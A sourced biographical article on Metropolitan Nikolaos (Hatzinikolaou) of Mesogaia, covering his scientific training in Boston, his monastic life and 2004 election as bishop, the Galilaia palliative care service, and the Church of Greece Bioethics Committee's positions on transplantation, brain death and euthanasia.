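# Metropolitan Nikolaos of Mesogaia: from science at Harvard and MIT to Orthodox bishop and bioethicist

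## Scientific training and research, from Thessaloniki to Boston

Nikolaos Hatzinikolaou (born in Thessaloniki on 13 April 1954) is a Greek Orthodox bishop who trained as a physicist and worked as a biomedical researcher in Boston before he became a monk. He has been Metropolitan of Mesogaia and Lavreotiki, in eastern Attica, since 2004, and was still in office on 12 May 2026, when the University of West Attica gave him an honorary doctorate (Στρουμπάκος, *Επίτιμος Διδάκτορας του Πανεπιστημίου Δυτικής Αττικής αναγορεύτηκε ο Μητροπολίτης Μεσογαίας Νικόλαος*, 2026). Since 1998 he has also chaired the Bioethics Committee of the Church of Greece, which prepares the Church's positions on medicine and the life sciences. The Church of Greece is the self-governing Orthodox Church of most of the country, headed by the Archbishop of Athens. A metropolitan in this Church is a bishop who governs a diocese,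 called a metropolis. The Church's highest authority is the Hierarchy, the assembly of all its diocesan bishops, also called the Holy Synod of the Hierarchy. In his enthronement speech, *Ενθρονιστήριος Λόγος* (2004), Nikolaos called the Holy Synod the Church's supreme authority. A smaller body of bishops, the Standing Holy Synod, runs the Church between the Hierarchy's meetings.

The account of his scientific years rests mostly on short biographies from his diocese, a publisher, a conference and several Orthodox websites. They agree on the outline but differ on whether he finished his doctorate in Boston and whether he ever worked for NASA.

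### From physics to biomedical engineering

He studied physics at the University of Thessaloniki and graduated with distinction in 1976, according to an online profile, *Exceeding the bounds of science and devoted to Orthodoxy*. After military service, he earned a Master of Arts in astrophysics at Harvard and then a Master of Science in mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then did his doctoral studies in Health Sciences and Technology (HST), a joint programme of Harvard and MIT. The official biography published by his diocese, the Metropolis of Mesogaia and Lavreotiki, lists the same degrees. No biography gives a date for either master's degree.

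Nobody has recorded why he left astrophysics for engineering. Physics had taught him mechanics and mathematics, and astrophysicists use both, often to study moving gas, which obeys much the same equations as moving liquid, but any link between this and his change of field is a guess. His own remarks suggest that he was not drawn to astrophysics mainly for professional reasons. In a television interview reported by Poimin.gr, a Greek church news site, he named medicine and astrophysics as his research, said that he had started with astrophysics, and added that the magic for his soul came from the universe.

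His later research began to take shape at MIT, where he studied fluid mechanics and mathematical physiology, which describes the workings of the body in equations. At HST he applied both to haemodynamics, the study of how blood flows through the heart and vessels. The usual label of "astrophysicist" therefore fits only one stage of his training. In an October 2016 interview published as *Mankind's Greatest Error* (Goroshkova, 2016), he accepted the label but said that his main field of research had been medicine.

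### Diagnosing a heart valve by its sound

*Exceeding the bounds of science and devoted to Orthodoxy* gives the most specific description of his research, saying that he worked on inventing, designing and studying a non-invasive method for diagnosing heart valve disease by analysing sound. Sanidopoulos (2014), in *A Gifted Scientist Who Became an Orthodox Bishop*, describes the project in almost the same words, so the two accounts probably share an original and should count as one source.

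A heart valve opens to let blood forward and closes to stop it from flowing back. When disease narrows the opening, the same volume of blood has to pass through a smaller hole in the same fraction of a second, so it speeds up. If the open area is halved, the average speed doubles. The fast jet breaks up into eddies in the wider vessel beyond the valve. This turbulence shakes the vessel wall and surrounding tissue, and a doctor with a stethoscope hears the shaking as a murmur.

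A leaking valve also produces a murmur, because the blood flowing backwards has to squeeze through a narrow gap too. *An investigation into the effects of heart disease on flow waveform indices* explains that a narrowed aortic valve (the valve between the heart and the body's main artery) is heard while the heart contracts, but a leaking one is heard while it refills.

Textbooks have a rule of thumb for how much pressure the blood loses in the jet. It is background to the field and not a result of his:

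Δp ≈ 4v²

Here v is the speed of the jet in metres per second and Δp is the pressure drop across the valve in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the unit used for blood pressure. The rule is Bernoulli's principle in medical units. The drop is half the density of blood times the speed squared. Blood has a density of about 1,060 kilograms per cubic metre, so converting from pascals to mmHg gives a factor very close to 4. A jet at 1 m/s corresponds to a drop of 4 mmHg, which hardly matters to the heart. At 4 m/s the drop is 64 mmHg, a heavy extra load on a heart that normally pumps at around 120 mmHg.

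Researchers had already measured the link between turbulent blood flow and heart murmurs by the time he was a student. *Turbulent Blood Flow in Humans (1976)* reported that murmurs became audible at the chest wall once the power of the turbulence passed about 0.3 microwatts per square centimetre, and that doctors graded them louder as the power rose. Tests with a pig's valve in a cast of the aorta confirmed the pattern.

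Besides measuring a murmur's loudness, researchers can split a recording of it into its component frequencies, which carry information about the flow that produced them. For example, eddies that break away from an obstacle at a regular rate produce a tone whose pitch depends on the speed of the flow and the size of the obstacle. In *A Quantitative, Comparative Study of Sound Produced in vitro by Pulsatile Flow*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Suobank (1983) tried frequency analysis on three designs of artificial aortic valve in a laboratory flow rig. He added artificial overgrowth to two of the valves to imitate failure, and the sounds changed in ways that carried information about the fault. The sounds also changed with the pulse rate and the volume of each beat, even when the valve was healthy, so diagnosing a patient this way requires telling the two kinds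 of change apart.

The problem was a sensible one for an engineer in Boston to take up. Some years earlier, MIT's mechanical engineering department had accepted a doctoral thesis on a related subject, *Turbulent pseudo-sound production in atherosclerotic arteries* (1974). There was also a medical need. In *Doppler Ultrasound Assessment of Prosthetic Heart Valves*, a report on a grant that ran from July 1986 to June 1987, Yoganathan noted that doctors had been limited to cardiac catheterisation when they evaluated artificial valves in patients. This procedure, which involves threading a tube into the heart, measures pressures and flows but not velocity or turbulence. If it worked, a microphone on the chest would be cheaper and safer.

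Researchers were still studying the question in 2021, when Bailoor, Seo and colleagues, in *Detecting Aortic Valve Anomaly From Induced Murmurs*, used computer models of blood flow to find out what can be learned from a murmur about a replacement valve. They did so partly because standard imaging is expensive and has to be done in a hospital.

It is unknown how far Nikolaos himself got. Neither account of the project gives a number of patients or a rate of correct diagnoses, or mentions a prototype. The diocese does not mention heart sounds and lists only the broader fields of biofluid dynamics, mathematical physiology and haemodynamics. It is credible that he worked on the problem, since the description is specific and suits his training, but no one has shown that he solved it, and none of his biographers says he did.

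### Hospitals, consulting and teaching

According to the diocese, he worked as a researcher and scientific associate at three Boston hospitals: in the vascular laboratory of New England Deaconess Hospital, the anaesthesiology department of Massachusetts General Hospital and the intensive care unit of Boston Children's Hospital. The vascular laboratory was an obvious place for a specialist in blood flow, and the other two posts also fit, because anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors monitor a patient's blood pressure and circulation minute by minute. There is no record of what his scientific work involved at any of the three. At Boston Children's, where he spent four years, he also joined a group effort to support sick children and their families.

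Sanidopoulos places the four years of hospital work after Nikolaos finished his studies, which he dates to 1986, but the other known dates do not leave enough time. OrthodoxWiki's *Nicholas (Hatzinikolaou) of Mesogaia* places him back in Greece in about 1987, and Sanidopoulos places him on Mount Athos, the monastic peninsula in northern Greece, in January 1988. Either he did much of the hospital research while he was still a doctoral student, which would be quite normal in a programme such as HST, or one of the dates is wrong. The first explanation seems more plausible, because OrthodoxWiki describes the research as something he did in addition to his studies.

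He also spent two years as a consultant on space medical technology. This presumably means equipment for looking after crews' health in flight, though no biography describes a device or project.

Nikolaos continued to teach haemodynamics after he had left laboratory research and become a priest. According to Sanidopoulos, he taught a seminar on biofluids and haemodynamics at Harvard and MIT for two semesters, and a course on haemodynamics and vascular disease at the University of Crete's medical school from 1990. He also taught at the University of Athens medical school. OrthodoxWiki says his teaching in Greece began in 1991 and describes it as a mixture of medical, bioethical and theological courses. He was already a priest by either date. Although he kept teaching science, he spoke in *Χειροτονητήριος Λόγος* (2004), the speech at his ordination as bishop, of the calling that had changed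 him from a scientist into a priest and monk.

### NASA and the doctorate

The diocese describes his consulting work most cautiously, calling him a scientific adviser to "large companies" without naming them or mentioning NASA. Sanidopoulos and *Exceeding the bounds of science and devoted to Orthodoxy* both describe him as a consultant to NASA and to Arthur D. Little, an American consulting firm. *Hadjinikolaou p. Nikolaos*, an author note from the publisher En Plo Editions, calls him a scientific associate of both, and OrthodoxWiki calls him a "scientific colleague" at NASA.

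These versions may be closer than they look. If Arthur D. Little was working for NASA and hired him for that work, "adviser to companies" would be accurate and "consultant to NASA" would be a loose description of the same job. This is conjecture, however, and no biography states it. His own answer does not settle the matter either. When Goroshkova asked a question that assumed he had worked for NASA, he replied that NASA "also used astrophysical medicine" and that he had "united all the technologies". The English text was translated from Greek through Russian, so the exact wording may be unreliable, but the reply does not identify an employer. The available evidence seems to support the two years of consulting on space medicine, but not a post at NASA itself.

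The doctorate matters more, because people tend to repeat a credential like "a PhD from Harvard and MIT". Sanidopoulos reports that Nikolaos received a PhD in biomedical engineering through HST in 1986. En Plo Editions also credits him with a PhD but gives no date or subject. OrthodoxWiki attributes the doctorate to MIT alone and doesn't mention HST. This last difference may be trivial, since a student in a joint programme can receive the diploma from one of the two universities.

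The diocese's biography is harder to explain away. It describes his "doctoral studies" at HST and the fields they focused on but never says that he received the degree. The text is otherwise specific about his degrees, naming both of his American science degrees, both of the theology degrees he took in Boston, and his doctorate in bioethics from Thessaloniki, which it dates to 2003. The Delphi Economic Forum's speaker biography, *Metropolitan Nicholaos*, makes the same distinction, saying that he pursued "Ph.D. studies" under HST but "holds" the doctorate in bioethics. *Exceeding the bounds of science and devoted to Orthodoxy* mentions a doctorate in its opening summary but only doctoral studies in the detailed account that follows.

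This may not be significant, because Greek biographies often describe a course of study without stating the degree, and the Forum may have worked from a text that his office supplied. Still, a diocese has every reason to mention a doctorate from Harvard and MIT if its bishop has one. The title "Dr" does not settle the question, since his bioethics doctorate would account for it, and he also has honorary doctorates.

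A thesis would settle the matter, but two general web searches, pairing MIT with the spellings Hatzinikolaou and Hadjinikolaou, turned up none by him. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not cover library catalogues, PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), patent registers or the spelling Chatzinikolaou, which the Delphi Economic Forum uses. None of the biographies cites a thesis title, a scientific paper or a patent.

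Anything he wrote in Boston may also be under a different first name. According to OrthodoxWiki, he received the name Nicholas when he became a monk in March 1989, and none of the biographies gives an earlier one. The obvious next step would be to search the Harvard and MIT catalogues by surname, in all three spellings, for the years around 1986. Until someone finds the thesis or a record of the degree, the safest wording is the diocese's own, that he did doctoral studies at HST.

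## Theology, monastic life and election as bishop

Nikolaos earned a Master of Theological Studies and a Master of Theology at Holy Cross Greek Orthodox School of Theology in Brookline, next to Boston. The Metropolis of Mesogaia and Lavreotiki says he took them alongside his scientific research. Sanidopoulos writes that he went back to Boston for them, and places this after his teaching in Crete in 1990. That order cannot be right, because Sanidopoulos also writes that he served in Athens from May 1990. On the same dates, he could have returned to Boston between his doctorate and Mount Athos, but he would have had little time for two degrees. The diocese's account is simpler, and OrthodoxWiki also places the theology degrees before his return to Greece in about 1987.

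### Why he left research

In OrthoChristian's *Every One of Us is a Potential Saint*, a 2019 interview, Nikolaos said that he had called himself an atheist from the age of seventeen until he was about twenty-two. He told Poimin.gr that he had used the word but did not think it was true of him, because he was searching and had not rejected anything. He turned twenty-two in April 1976, the year he graduated in physics from Thessaloniki. If he remembers his age correctly, his unbelief ended before he started at Harvard, so his laboratory work in Boston cannot explain the change.

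Interviewers have often asked him why he gave up science. He told *Φωτεινές Ημέρες*, a magazine of the American College of Greece, that research had been a delight but that life in the Church was incomparably greater. He asked which is higher, if God exists, communion with God or the study of God's works, and said he had not doubted his decision for a second. When Λιναρδάκη (2018) asked why he had left a brilliant career, he objected that the question made the priesthood sound second-rate. He said science had taught him to think and the Church was teaching him to love. He told OrthoChristian that someone who has the chance to fly to heaven cannot bear to "wander along the earth".

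He gave these answers as a bishop, long after the event. In them he compares two ways of life in general terms and doesn't identify a moment when he made up his mind. In the most personal version, on Poimin.gr, he says that he wanted something beyond the universe he was studying and that his soul could not get its fill.

### From Mount Athos to Vyronas

Nikolaos first encountered Mount Athos while he was still an unbeliever, when he and his brother visited Paisios, an Athonite monk whom the Orthodox Church now honours as a saint. When they told him they were physicists, Paisios said they should split the atom of the self, which would release enough energy to escape the Earth's gravity. Nikolaos told OrthoChristian that he liked the image but did not believe Paisios's stories of miracles and was a little afraid of him. He also heard Paisios joke to a schoolboy that he accepted only university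 graduates. Nikolaos later went back with his diploma, though he said that Paisios generally accepted no one.

A few days before he left ordinary life for good, Nikolaos visited Porphyrios, another well-known elder. He described the visit in *Χειροτονητήριος Λόγος*, his speech at his consecration as bishop. Porphyrios became very agitated and kept repeating that Nikolaos would suffer a great deal in his life. Nikolaos asked whether he should give up his plans. After several minutes of tearful silence, Porphyrios grew calm, kissed him and gave his blessing. Nikolaos said that he resolved then never to refuse his cross, and this became his main reason for accepting election in 2004.

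The diocese says that he lived on Athos for two and a half years, which fits Sanidopoulos's dates of January 1988 to May 1990, a span of twenty-eight months. According to OrthodoxWiki, he spent two years there before becoming a monk, which would put his arrival in early 1987. On Sanidopoulos's dates, he became a monk and a priest partway through his stay, though not on Athos. Metropolitan Sebastianos, whose diocese included Konitsa in north-western Greece, tonsured him at Stomion monastery there, on 18 March 1989 according to OrthodoxWiki. Tonsure is the rite in which a man becomes a monk. He takes vows and a new name, and the celebrant cuts locks of his hair.

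Sebastianos ordained him a deacon the next day, 19 March, and a priest on 10 September. A deacon holds the lowest of the three ordained ranks and assists at services, but only a priest or a bishop can celebrate the Eucharist. An Orthodox monk who is also a priest is called a hieromonk.

He served as a hieromonk at the Church of the Ascension in Vyronas, a suburb of Athens, from May 1990 to April 2004. The church is a metochion, or dependency, of Simonopetra, a monastery on Mount Athos. He enrolled as a monk of Simonopetra only in 1994, four years after he started serving at the church, and the diocese does not explain the gap. In April 2000 he received the great schema, the highest grade of Orthodox monasticism, at a small hermitage belonging to the monastery.

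In his consecration speech he described his work in these years as mostly pastoral. He listened to people who were ill, in doubt or burdened by what they had done, and said his stole, the strip of cloth a priest wears to hear confession, was in tatters from use. By 2004 he was also running a bioethics centre in Athens and the Church's Bioethics Committee.

Mount Athos belongs to the Ecumenical Patriarchate in Constantinople (now Istanbul), the first in honour among the Orthodox Churches, and its clergy pray for the Patriarch by name at services. Nikolaos kept this habit from Athos every day for fifteen years, although he also held a responsible post in the Church of Greece. He thought he might be the only priest in the Athens basin who prayed for the Patriarch in this way.

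### The election of April 2004

Article 17 of the Church's charter, which Orthodoxia News Agency (2019) reprinted in *Η διαδικασία «Περί Εκλογής Μητροπολιτών»*, allows only the Hierarchy to elect a metropolitan and requires it to choose from a list of eligible clergy. The synod of the Ecumenical Patriarchate can suggest qualified candidates for the list. The bishops vote by secret ballot, first to draw up a shortlist of three and then to choose one. The charter is also a law of the Greek state, which completes the process with a presidential decree.

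In 2004 the Patriarchate and the Church of Greece were in dispute over the list of candidates for dioceses in the "New Lands", the regions that Greece gained in the Balkan Wars. Archbishop Christodoulos of Athens set out the dispute in *Εισήγησις* (2004), his address to the extraordinary session of the Hierarchy on 26 April. These dioceses belong to the Patriarchate, but in 1928 it handed their administration to the Church of Greece in trust and on conditions, the fifth of which dealt with the list. Three of the dioceses were vacant: Thessaloniki, Eleftheroupolis, and Servia and Kozani.

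The Patriarchate wanted the list sent to it for approval, and wanted any names it added to stand without a further vote. Christodoulos was willing to send the list but insisted that the Hierarchy make the final decision on any additions, as the charter required. Otherwise, he argued, the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, might annul the elections. The Patriarchate replied that this made the 1928 agreement depend on whatever Greek law was in force.

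Several delegations travelled to Constantinople that winter, and the two sides nearly settled. On 31 March the Patriarchate approved the list without adding names, but it still wanted the full Hierarchy to ratify the compromise and would allow the bishops to transfer a serving metropolitan only to Thessaloniki. On 24 April it accused the Church of Greece of seeking a rupture. Two days later Christodoulos told the bishops that Constantinople was threatening sanctions. He asked them to ratify the compromise, leave the remaining questions to the Standing Holy Synod and hold the elections at once. Christodoulos was a party to the dispute, and he presents the Athenian side as patient in his account.

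The Hierarchy elected Nikolaos that same day. Mesogaia and Lavreotiki is in Attica, outside the New Lands, so the quarrel did not directly concern his diocese. The bishops seem to have filled it together with the three disputed dioceses, since OrthodoxWiki cites an election notice that names all four. Neither Christodoulos's address, which he gave before the vote, nor any of the biographies records Nikolaos's vote count.

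Nikolaos said in his consecration speech that he had learned two months earlier that his candidacy was causing complications in the dispute, and had asked Christodoulos in writing to take him off the list. He did not say what the complications were. His position as an Athonite monk who prayed for the Patriarch while working for Athens may have contributed, but that is a guess.

### A reluctant bishop

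Christodoulos consecrated Nikolaos on 30 April 2004 in the cathedral of Athens, with fifteen other bishops assisting. His enthronement, the separate ceremony that installs a bishop in his own diocese, took place on 26 June in Spata, a town in eastern Attica, though Sanidopoulos uses the term for the April consecration. Nikolaos opened his speech in Spata, *Ενθρονιστήριος Λόγος* ("Enthronement Address"), with Saint Paul's verse about a great door opening and many adversaries.

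In an unusual speech at his consecration, he said that he felt unprepared, had no vision for the office, did not know what a bishop's task involved and was not excited by the prospect. He asked how he could exchange the name of "father" for the harsh title of "despot", the usual Greek form of address for a bishop, or simple dress for clothes that recalled the Byzantine emperors. He worried that the people of eastern Attica would suffer because he had consented, perhaps thoughtlessly. He also called himself poor in theology, despite two master's degrees and a doctorate, because a bishop needs theology that he has lived.

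New bishops are expected to say they are unworthy, so some of what he said can be discounted. His account of earlier refusals is more credible, because he addressed it to Christodoulos, who was present and knew the facts. About four years earlier, he had refused to go on the list of eligible clergy, and the Church entered his name while he was away on Mount Athos. He had also turned down the post of the Archbishop's spokesman and, later, a persistent proposal that he become a bishop. He said he accepted in 2004 because, under the circumstances, the office was a trial rather than an honour, and he could not refuse his cross as he could an honour.

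He then said he was consciously taking the monk as his model, someone who has replaced thinking with prayer and arguments with patience. He concluded that a priest should be the poorest of the faithful and a bishop the poorest of the priests. He would not impose the rule for priests on anyone, but he considered the rule for bishops non-negotiable for himself. He asked the politicians present not to treat him as a senior civil servant with a monthly salary and holiday bonuses.

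He appears to have kept to this. Λιναρδάκη suggested in 2018 that he had given up his state salary in protest against a planned electronic citizen's card. He denied the connection and said he did not want to be a paid employee, since his work was a ministry and he had no expenses. The only evidence is his own word, but he gave the same reason fourteen years apart. In the same interview he defended state salaries for other clergy as repayment of a debt for property the state had taken from the Church.

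In much of the rest of the speech, he tried to make peace. He said he could not see a difference between Constantinople and Athens, and that where he and the Patriarchate disagreed, he would rather assume he was wrong. In his view, the dispute would end when someone who was perhaps not to blame accepted an injustice. Four days earlier, Christodoulos had told the same bishops that the Church of Greece was not used to taking threats from anyone.

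Nikolaos still holds the office more than twenty-two years later. On 5 December 2026, the eve of his name day, he presided at Great Vespers at the Saint Nicholas shrine church in Flushing, New York (Ambrosino, 2026, *Metropolitan breaks name-day custom for Queens visit*).

### Galilaia

The best-documented work of his time as bishop is Galilaia ("Galilee"), a free palliative care service in Spata. Palliative care treats pain and other distress in people with life-threatening illness, and supports their families, without necessarily trying to cure the disease.

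The diocese traces Galilaia to his four years at Boston Children's Hospital, where he helped to support children who were often terminally ill, and to his later work as a priest, which brought him into daily contact with pain and death. His own explanation, quoted by Ορφανίδη (2017), is less specific. He mentions wide contact with human suffering, the needs of cancer patients and the lack of any organisation to meet them, but not Boston. The two explanations are compatible, but more than twenty years passed between his time at the hospital and the start of the service, and he spent much of that period hearing the troubles of people in Athens.

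Galilaia began in March 2010 with home care and later added a day centre. It works with the Agios Savvas cancer hospital in Athens. By 2017 Galilaia's director, Aliki Tserkezoglou, saw clear limits to home care. She explained that some patients had symptoms nobody could control at home, and that the economic crisis had made it very hard to get a dying cancer patient into a public hospital. *Almost there* (Tserkezoglou, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the service worked at that point.

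The answer was a hospice, a small residential unit for short stays, and Tserkezoglou described it as the first in Greece for adults with cancer. Building work started in June 2015 inside an existing structure next to the day centre. The hospice has nine beds, in five single and two double rooms. Tserkezoglou hoped to admit the first patients on 1 October 2017, and according to the diocese it opened that December. The plan was for 170 admissions a year, with 70 per cent of the beds occupied and an average stay of two weeks. The arithmetic roughly works:

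9 beds × 365 days × 0.7 ÷ 14 days ≈ 164 admissions

Private donors paid for the building, including the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care, which gave a grant towards one room. In 2017 Galilaia had no support from the state health system, although its director was asking the ministries for partial reimbursement. It relied heavily on volunteers, including its core managers. Alongside the professional team, more than 100 trained volunteers gave 13,000 hours a year, which Tserkezoglou equated to six full-time employees.

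Later figures come from Spyros Tsotakos, a psychologist and social worker who presented the service to students at the University of Athens. Galilaia cared for 41 patients in 2010, 217 in 2017 and 359 in 2023 (Tsotakos, 2024, *Μονάδα Ανακουφιστικής Φροντίδας «Γαλιλαία»*). These totals overlap because a patient whose care spans two calendar years is counted in both. New admissions do not overlap and total 1,982 people over the fourteen years. They rose from 121 in 2017 to 194 in 2018, the hospice's first full year.

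Tsotakos also found that about 76 per cent of patients first entered the service through home care and 23 per cent through the hospice, which opened nearly eight years later. These figures cannot show whether the hospice has reached its target of 170 admissions, because the hospice share excludes patients who started at home and moved into a bed later. Neither Tsotakos nor Tserkezoglou gives a budget or the number of paid staff.

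To be admitted to Galilaia, patients must live in the diocese, which has about 425,000 inhabitants, and give their consent. Most have cancer, usually of the digestive system, lung or breast. The diocese says that, on Nikolaos's initiative, Galilaia extended its care to neuromuscular diseases such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy and motor neurone disease, which weaken the muscles or the nerves that control them. The extension is small so far. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, accounts for 3 per cent of diagnoses. Tsotakos lists cancer, ALS and Parkinson's disease as grounds for admission, but not Duchenne.

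In 2017 Ορφανίδη reported that Nikolaos was organising two long-stay homes for neuromuscular patients, one in Cyprus and one in his own diocese, and a dementia centre in Paiania. The diocese's current biography mentions none of the three, so they may never have opened.

The Greek state has moved more slowly. It presented its first national plan for palliative care on 10 June 2026, when Galilaia had been working for sixteen years and was still free of charge (Orthodoxia News Agency, 2026, *Ιστορική στιγμή για τη «ΓΑΛΙΛΑΙΑ»*). Officials had only just finished drafting the decree that sets the conditions for opening palliative care units. The same agency reported that the deputy health minister, Marios Themistokleous, had called Galilaia a milestone for the country in September 2025. His superior, Adonis Georgiadis, spoke less carefully at the launch of the plan, promising that the state would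 soon build Greece's "first real" palliative care unit in Attica. He was talking about the public health service and presumably meant its first unit.

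## Leading the Church of Greece's work on bioethics

When Galilaia began in 2010, Nikolaos had been working on medical ethics for more than sixteen years. In December 1993, while he was a priest in Vyronas, he founded a centre for biomedical ethics in Athens and became its director. The Metropolis of Mesogaia and Lavreotiki calls the centre the first of its kind in Greece.

He received his doctorate in bioethics ten years later. OrthodoxWiki describes it as a Doctor of Theology in Christian ethics and sociology from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki. None of his biographers gives the thesis's title or describes its argument. By 2003 he had already chaired the Church's Bioethics Committee for more than four years, so he did not owe the post to the degree. The committee had also finished two of its four main texts by then. The University of Athens gave him an honorary doctorate in 2008,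 as did Panteion University in Athens in July 2020.

### The committee and its authority

The Church appointed the committee on 8 December 1998. Nine days later, a Greek law created the state's bioethics commission, according to that body's successor, the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics. Chaniotis (2016), in *Aspects of the contribution of Church of Greece and Orthodox Theology*, attributes the Church's decision to medical advances and the dilemmas they raised about the integrity of the person.

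According to the Church of Greece's *Bioethics Committee*, a short description of the body, its members study bioethical problems in depth and give answers that express the Church's position. The nine members are a representative of the Church, who chairs the committee, and three professors of theology, three of medicine, one of biology or genetics and one of law. The scientists and the lawyer therefore outnumber the theologians and the chairman by five to four. An undated Church of Greece list of members includes Andreas Karabinis, a professor of emergency medicine, and Ismini Kriari-Katrani, a constitutional lawyer. Outside the Church's own publications, a master's thesis in bioethics at the University of Crete also lists Nikolaos as president of the committee, and as one of the thesis's examiners (Αντωνακάκης, 2006).

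The committee's text on transplantation includes a plan that is the best guide to how a draft becomes a Church position. The Church would first declare, "in a low tone", that it could accept transplants. It would then hold seminars for confessors, and after that issue leaflets or hold a public conference. Finally, it would issue an encyclical, a formal letter to the faithful.

The second step was under way by the time the centre opened its new premises. In a speech marking the occasion, *Εκκλησία και Μεταμοσχεύσεις* ("Church and Transplants"), the speaker said that the Holy Synod had asked the committee to hold one meeting with confessors and one with doctors. The published version does not name the speaker, and its date, 1 January 2001, is a public holiday, so it may indicate only the year. Neither Nikolaos's later lecture on transplants nor his diocese's biography mentions an encyclical,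 so the last step may never have happened.

The four texts therefore carry the Holy Synod's name but not the authority of a final ruling. The speaker at the opening made this distinction himself, explaining that the committee had accepted brain death but that the Church was in no hurry. *Transplants and brain death* (2012), an essay on Vatopedi Monastery's website, goes further and denies that the Orthodox Church has reached a final position on transplants or that a committee could settle one for it. A ruling from a higher body was also unlikely. In a 2015 article, Nikolaos noted that the coming Holy and Great Council of the Orthodox Churches would refer to bioethics only in general terms.

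The committee wrote in its text on assisted reproduction that the Church avoids specific rules and excommunications in bioethics and leaves each person to find God's will in their own life. Its texts are mostly guidance for confessors and arguments addressed to legislators.

### Transplantation as a gift

The committee's first major text was the Church of Greece's *Basic Positions on the Ethics of Transplantations*, dated 10 December 1999. Its main rule is that people may donate organs if they have freely and knowingly chosen to. The committee started its reasoning from the donor, whereas most arguments for donation start from the patients who will die without an organ. It wrote that the goal "is not for the recipient to live" but for the donor to give. It argued that the donor gains more than the recipient, because the recipient gets parts of a mortal body while the donor gives from an immortal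 soul.

The committee rejected every form of presumed consent, in which the state treats people as donors unless they have objected, because it saw the value of donation in the giving. An organ that doctors take without anyone's decision to give it lacks that value, even if it saves a life. The committee also opposed bundling consent with a census or an identity card, because it believed people should decide with a clear mind and on an occasion meant only for that decision.

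Greece had just passed a transplant law that allowed doctors to remove organs if the relatives did not refuse. The committee objected that not refusing is different from giving. It added that someone such as an illegal immigrant, or a car crash victim alone in hospital whose family nobody could trace, would become a donor by default, and it called this "a blackmail of the conscience". It also argued that the rule breached the Greek constitution's articles on human dignity and the free development of the personality.

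The committee was less strict about relatives who say yes. It allowed them to decide for a patient who had left no instructions, provided that this did not go against the patient's will. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that nobody may presume what a donor wants. It described the exception as a "dispensation", the Orthodox practice of relaxing a rule out of pastoral care. It also suggested that the relatives are the real donors in such cases, which preserves the idea of donation as a gift, though one from the relatives rather than the patient.

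The committee encouraged living people to give a kidney, skin, bone marrow or blood. It ruled out taking organs from babies with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain. Their brain stem still works, so they are not brain-dead, and they cannot consent.

Nikolaos made the same case under his own name in *Μεταμοσχεύσεις: Πρόκληση για άλλη λογική* ("Transplants: A Challenge to Think Differently"), a lecture he gave after his election as bishop in 2004. He said he did not want to be taken as speaking for the Church. Some of his lines closely match the 1999 text, for example that under presumed consent the donor does not give anything but has something taken from him. The similarity fits the diocese's statement that he leads the group that drafts the Church's bioethical texts, although he may have been repeating what the committee had agreed.

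In 1999 the committee had put off judging artificial organs and organs from animals, but in the lecture he said that they were not a desirable solution. He accepted that they would remove the problem of brain death, but objected that they would solve the shortage mechanically and not spiritually.

### Is a brain-dead donor alive?

A brain-dead patient has permanently lost all brain function, but a ventilator keeps the lungs working and the heart goes on beating. The committee wrote that the Church "could accept" brain death as the irrevocable biological end of a person. It argued that the ventilator delays the body's decay but not the departure of the soul.

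It also asked for strict safeguards. Experts independent of the transplant team should make the diagnosis, adding a brain scan and an electroencephalogram, which records the brain's electrical activity, to the bedside examination. They should run the tests at least 24 hours after brain death occurs and film them. No one should ask whether the patient was a donor until this is done.

Some Orthodox critics reject the whole idea. One of the bluntest statements is the *Communiqué on Organ Transplantation and Donation* (2013) from the Church of the Genuine Orthodox Christians. This Church keeps the old calendar and has its own synod, separate from the Church of Greece. Its bishops ruled that death is the permanent end of heart and lung function, that a "brain-dead" patient is gravely ill, and that removing vital organs from such a patient is murder.

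Some people in the Church of Greece had doubts too. The speaker at the centre's opening said that respected Greek doctors had disputed brain death in newspapers and in the national medical association's journal, and that this had influenced many people in the Church. He added that Orthodox theology had developed around the heart, which has a special place in prayer. For the time being, the Church openly supported only the donation of tissues and paired organs such as kidneys.

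The first of the committee's two replies was to trust the doctors, whose view it called internationally unanimous. The Greek doctors' objections show that this was an overstatement even then. In his lecture, Nikolaos conceded that almost all the recent bioethics literature contained philosophical reservations about brain death, and he expected the concept to remain open to dispute. He still thought that a brain-dead person was dead, and he cited intensive-care doctors' comparison with a decapitated person whose other functions are maintained by a machine. He attributed stories of brain-dead people recovering to careless diagnosis.

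He also cited a University of Colorado survey of 183 senior clergy, hospital chaplains and seminarians. By his account, given partly from memory, 95 per cent of the chaplains accepted brain death as the death of the person, compared with 77 per cent of the seminarians and 62 per cent of the older clergy. He concluded that knowledge and experience of brain-dead patients make people more likely to accept this view. That is plausible, but people who already accept brain death may also be more willing to work in hospitals.

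The second reply is theological. The committee argued that even if the soul has not yet left, a donor who has chosen to give organs is also giving his or her life, and Christ said there is no greater love than to lay down one's life for one's friends. On this view, the donor's free choice matters more than the exact moment of death.

This second reply does not answer the critics' charge against the surgeon. It may clear the donor of suicide, but a victim's consent does not make killing lawful. The committee itself took that position three years later, when it rejected euthanasia even at the patient's request. The reply also does not cover donors whose relatives decided for them, since those donors never offered their lives. Nikolaos seems to have seen the difficulty, because in the lecture he allowed donation only if removing the organs did not kill a living person. If that condition holds,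 the case for taking organs from brain-dead patients depends on the medical argument.

### Euthanasia

The committee's English texts on the beginning and end of life appear in the Church of Greece's *Official Statements*. The euthanasia text dates from 6 November 2002, after the Netherlands and Belgium had moved to legalise it. Its main rule is that nobody may deliberately hasten a death, even if the patient asks, because life is a gift from God, who alone decides when it ends.

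The committee also gave arguments that do not depend on faith. It wrote that most people who ask to die are depressed, so their request may not be a sober decision. It argued that legal euthanasia would give power over patients to doctors and to relatives, who may have interests of their own, and that a right to die could become a threat to people who cannot afford their treatment. The committee believed that many patients would stop asking to die if others eased their pain and stayed with them, the kind of care Galilaia later offered.

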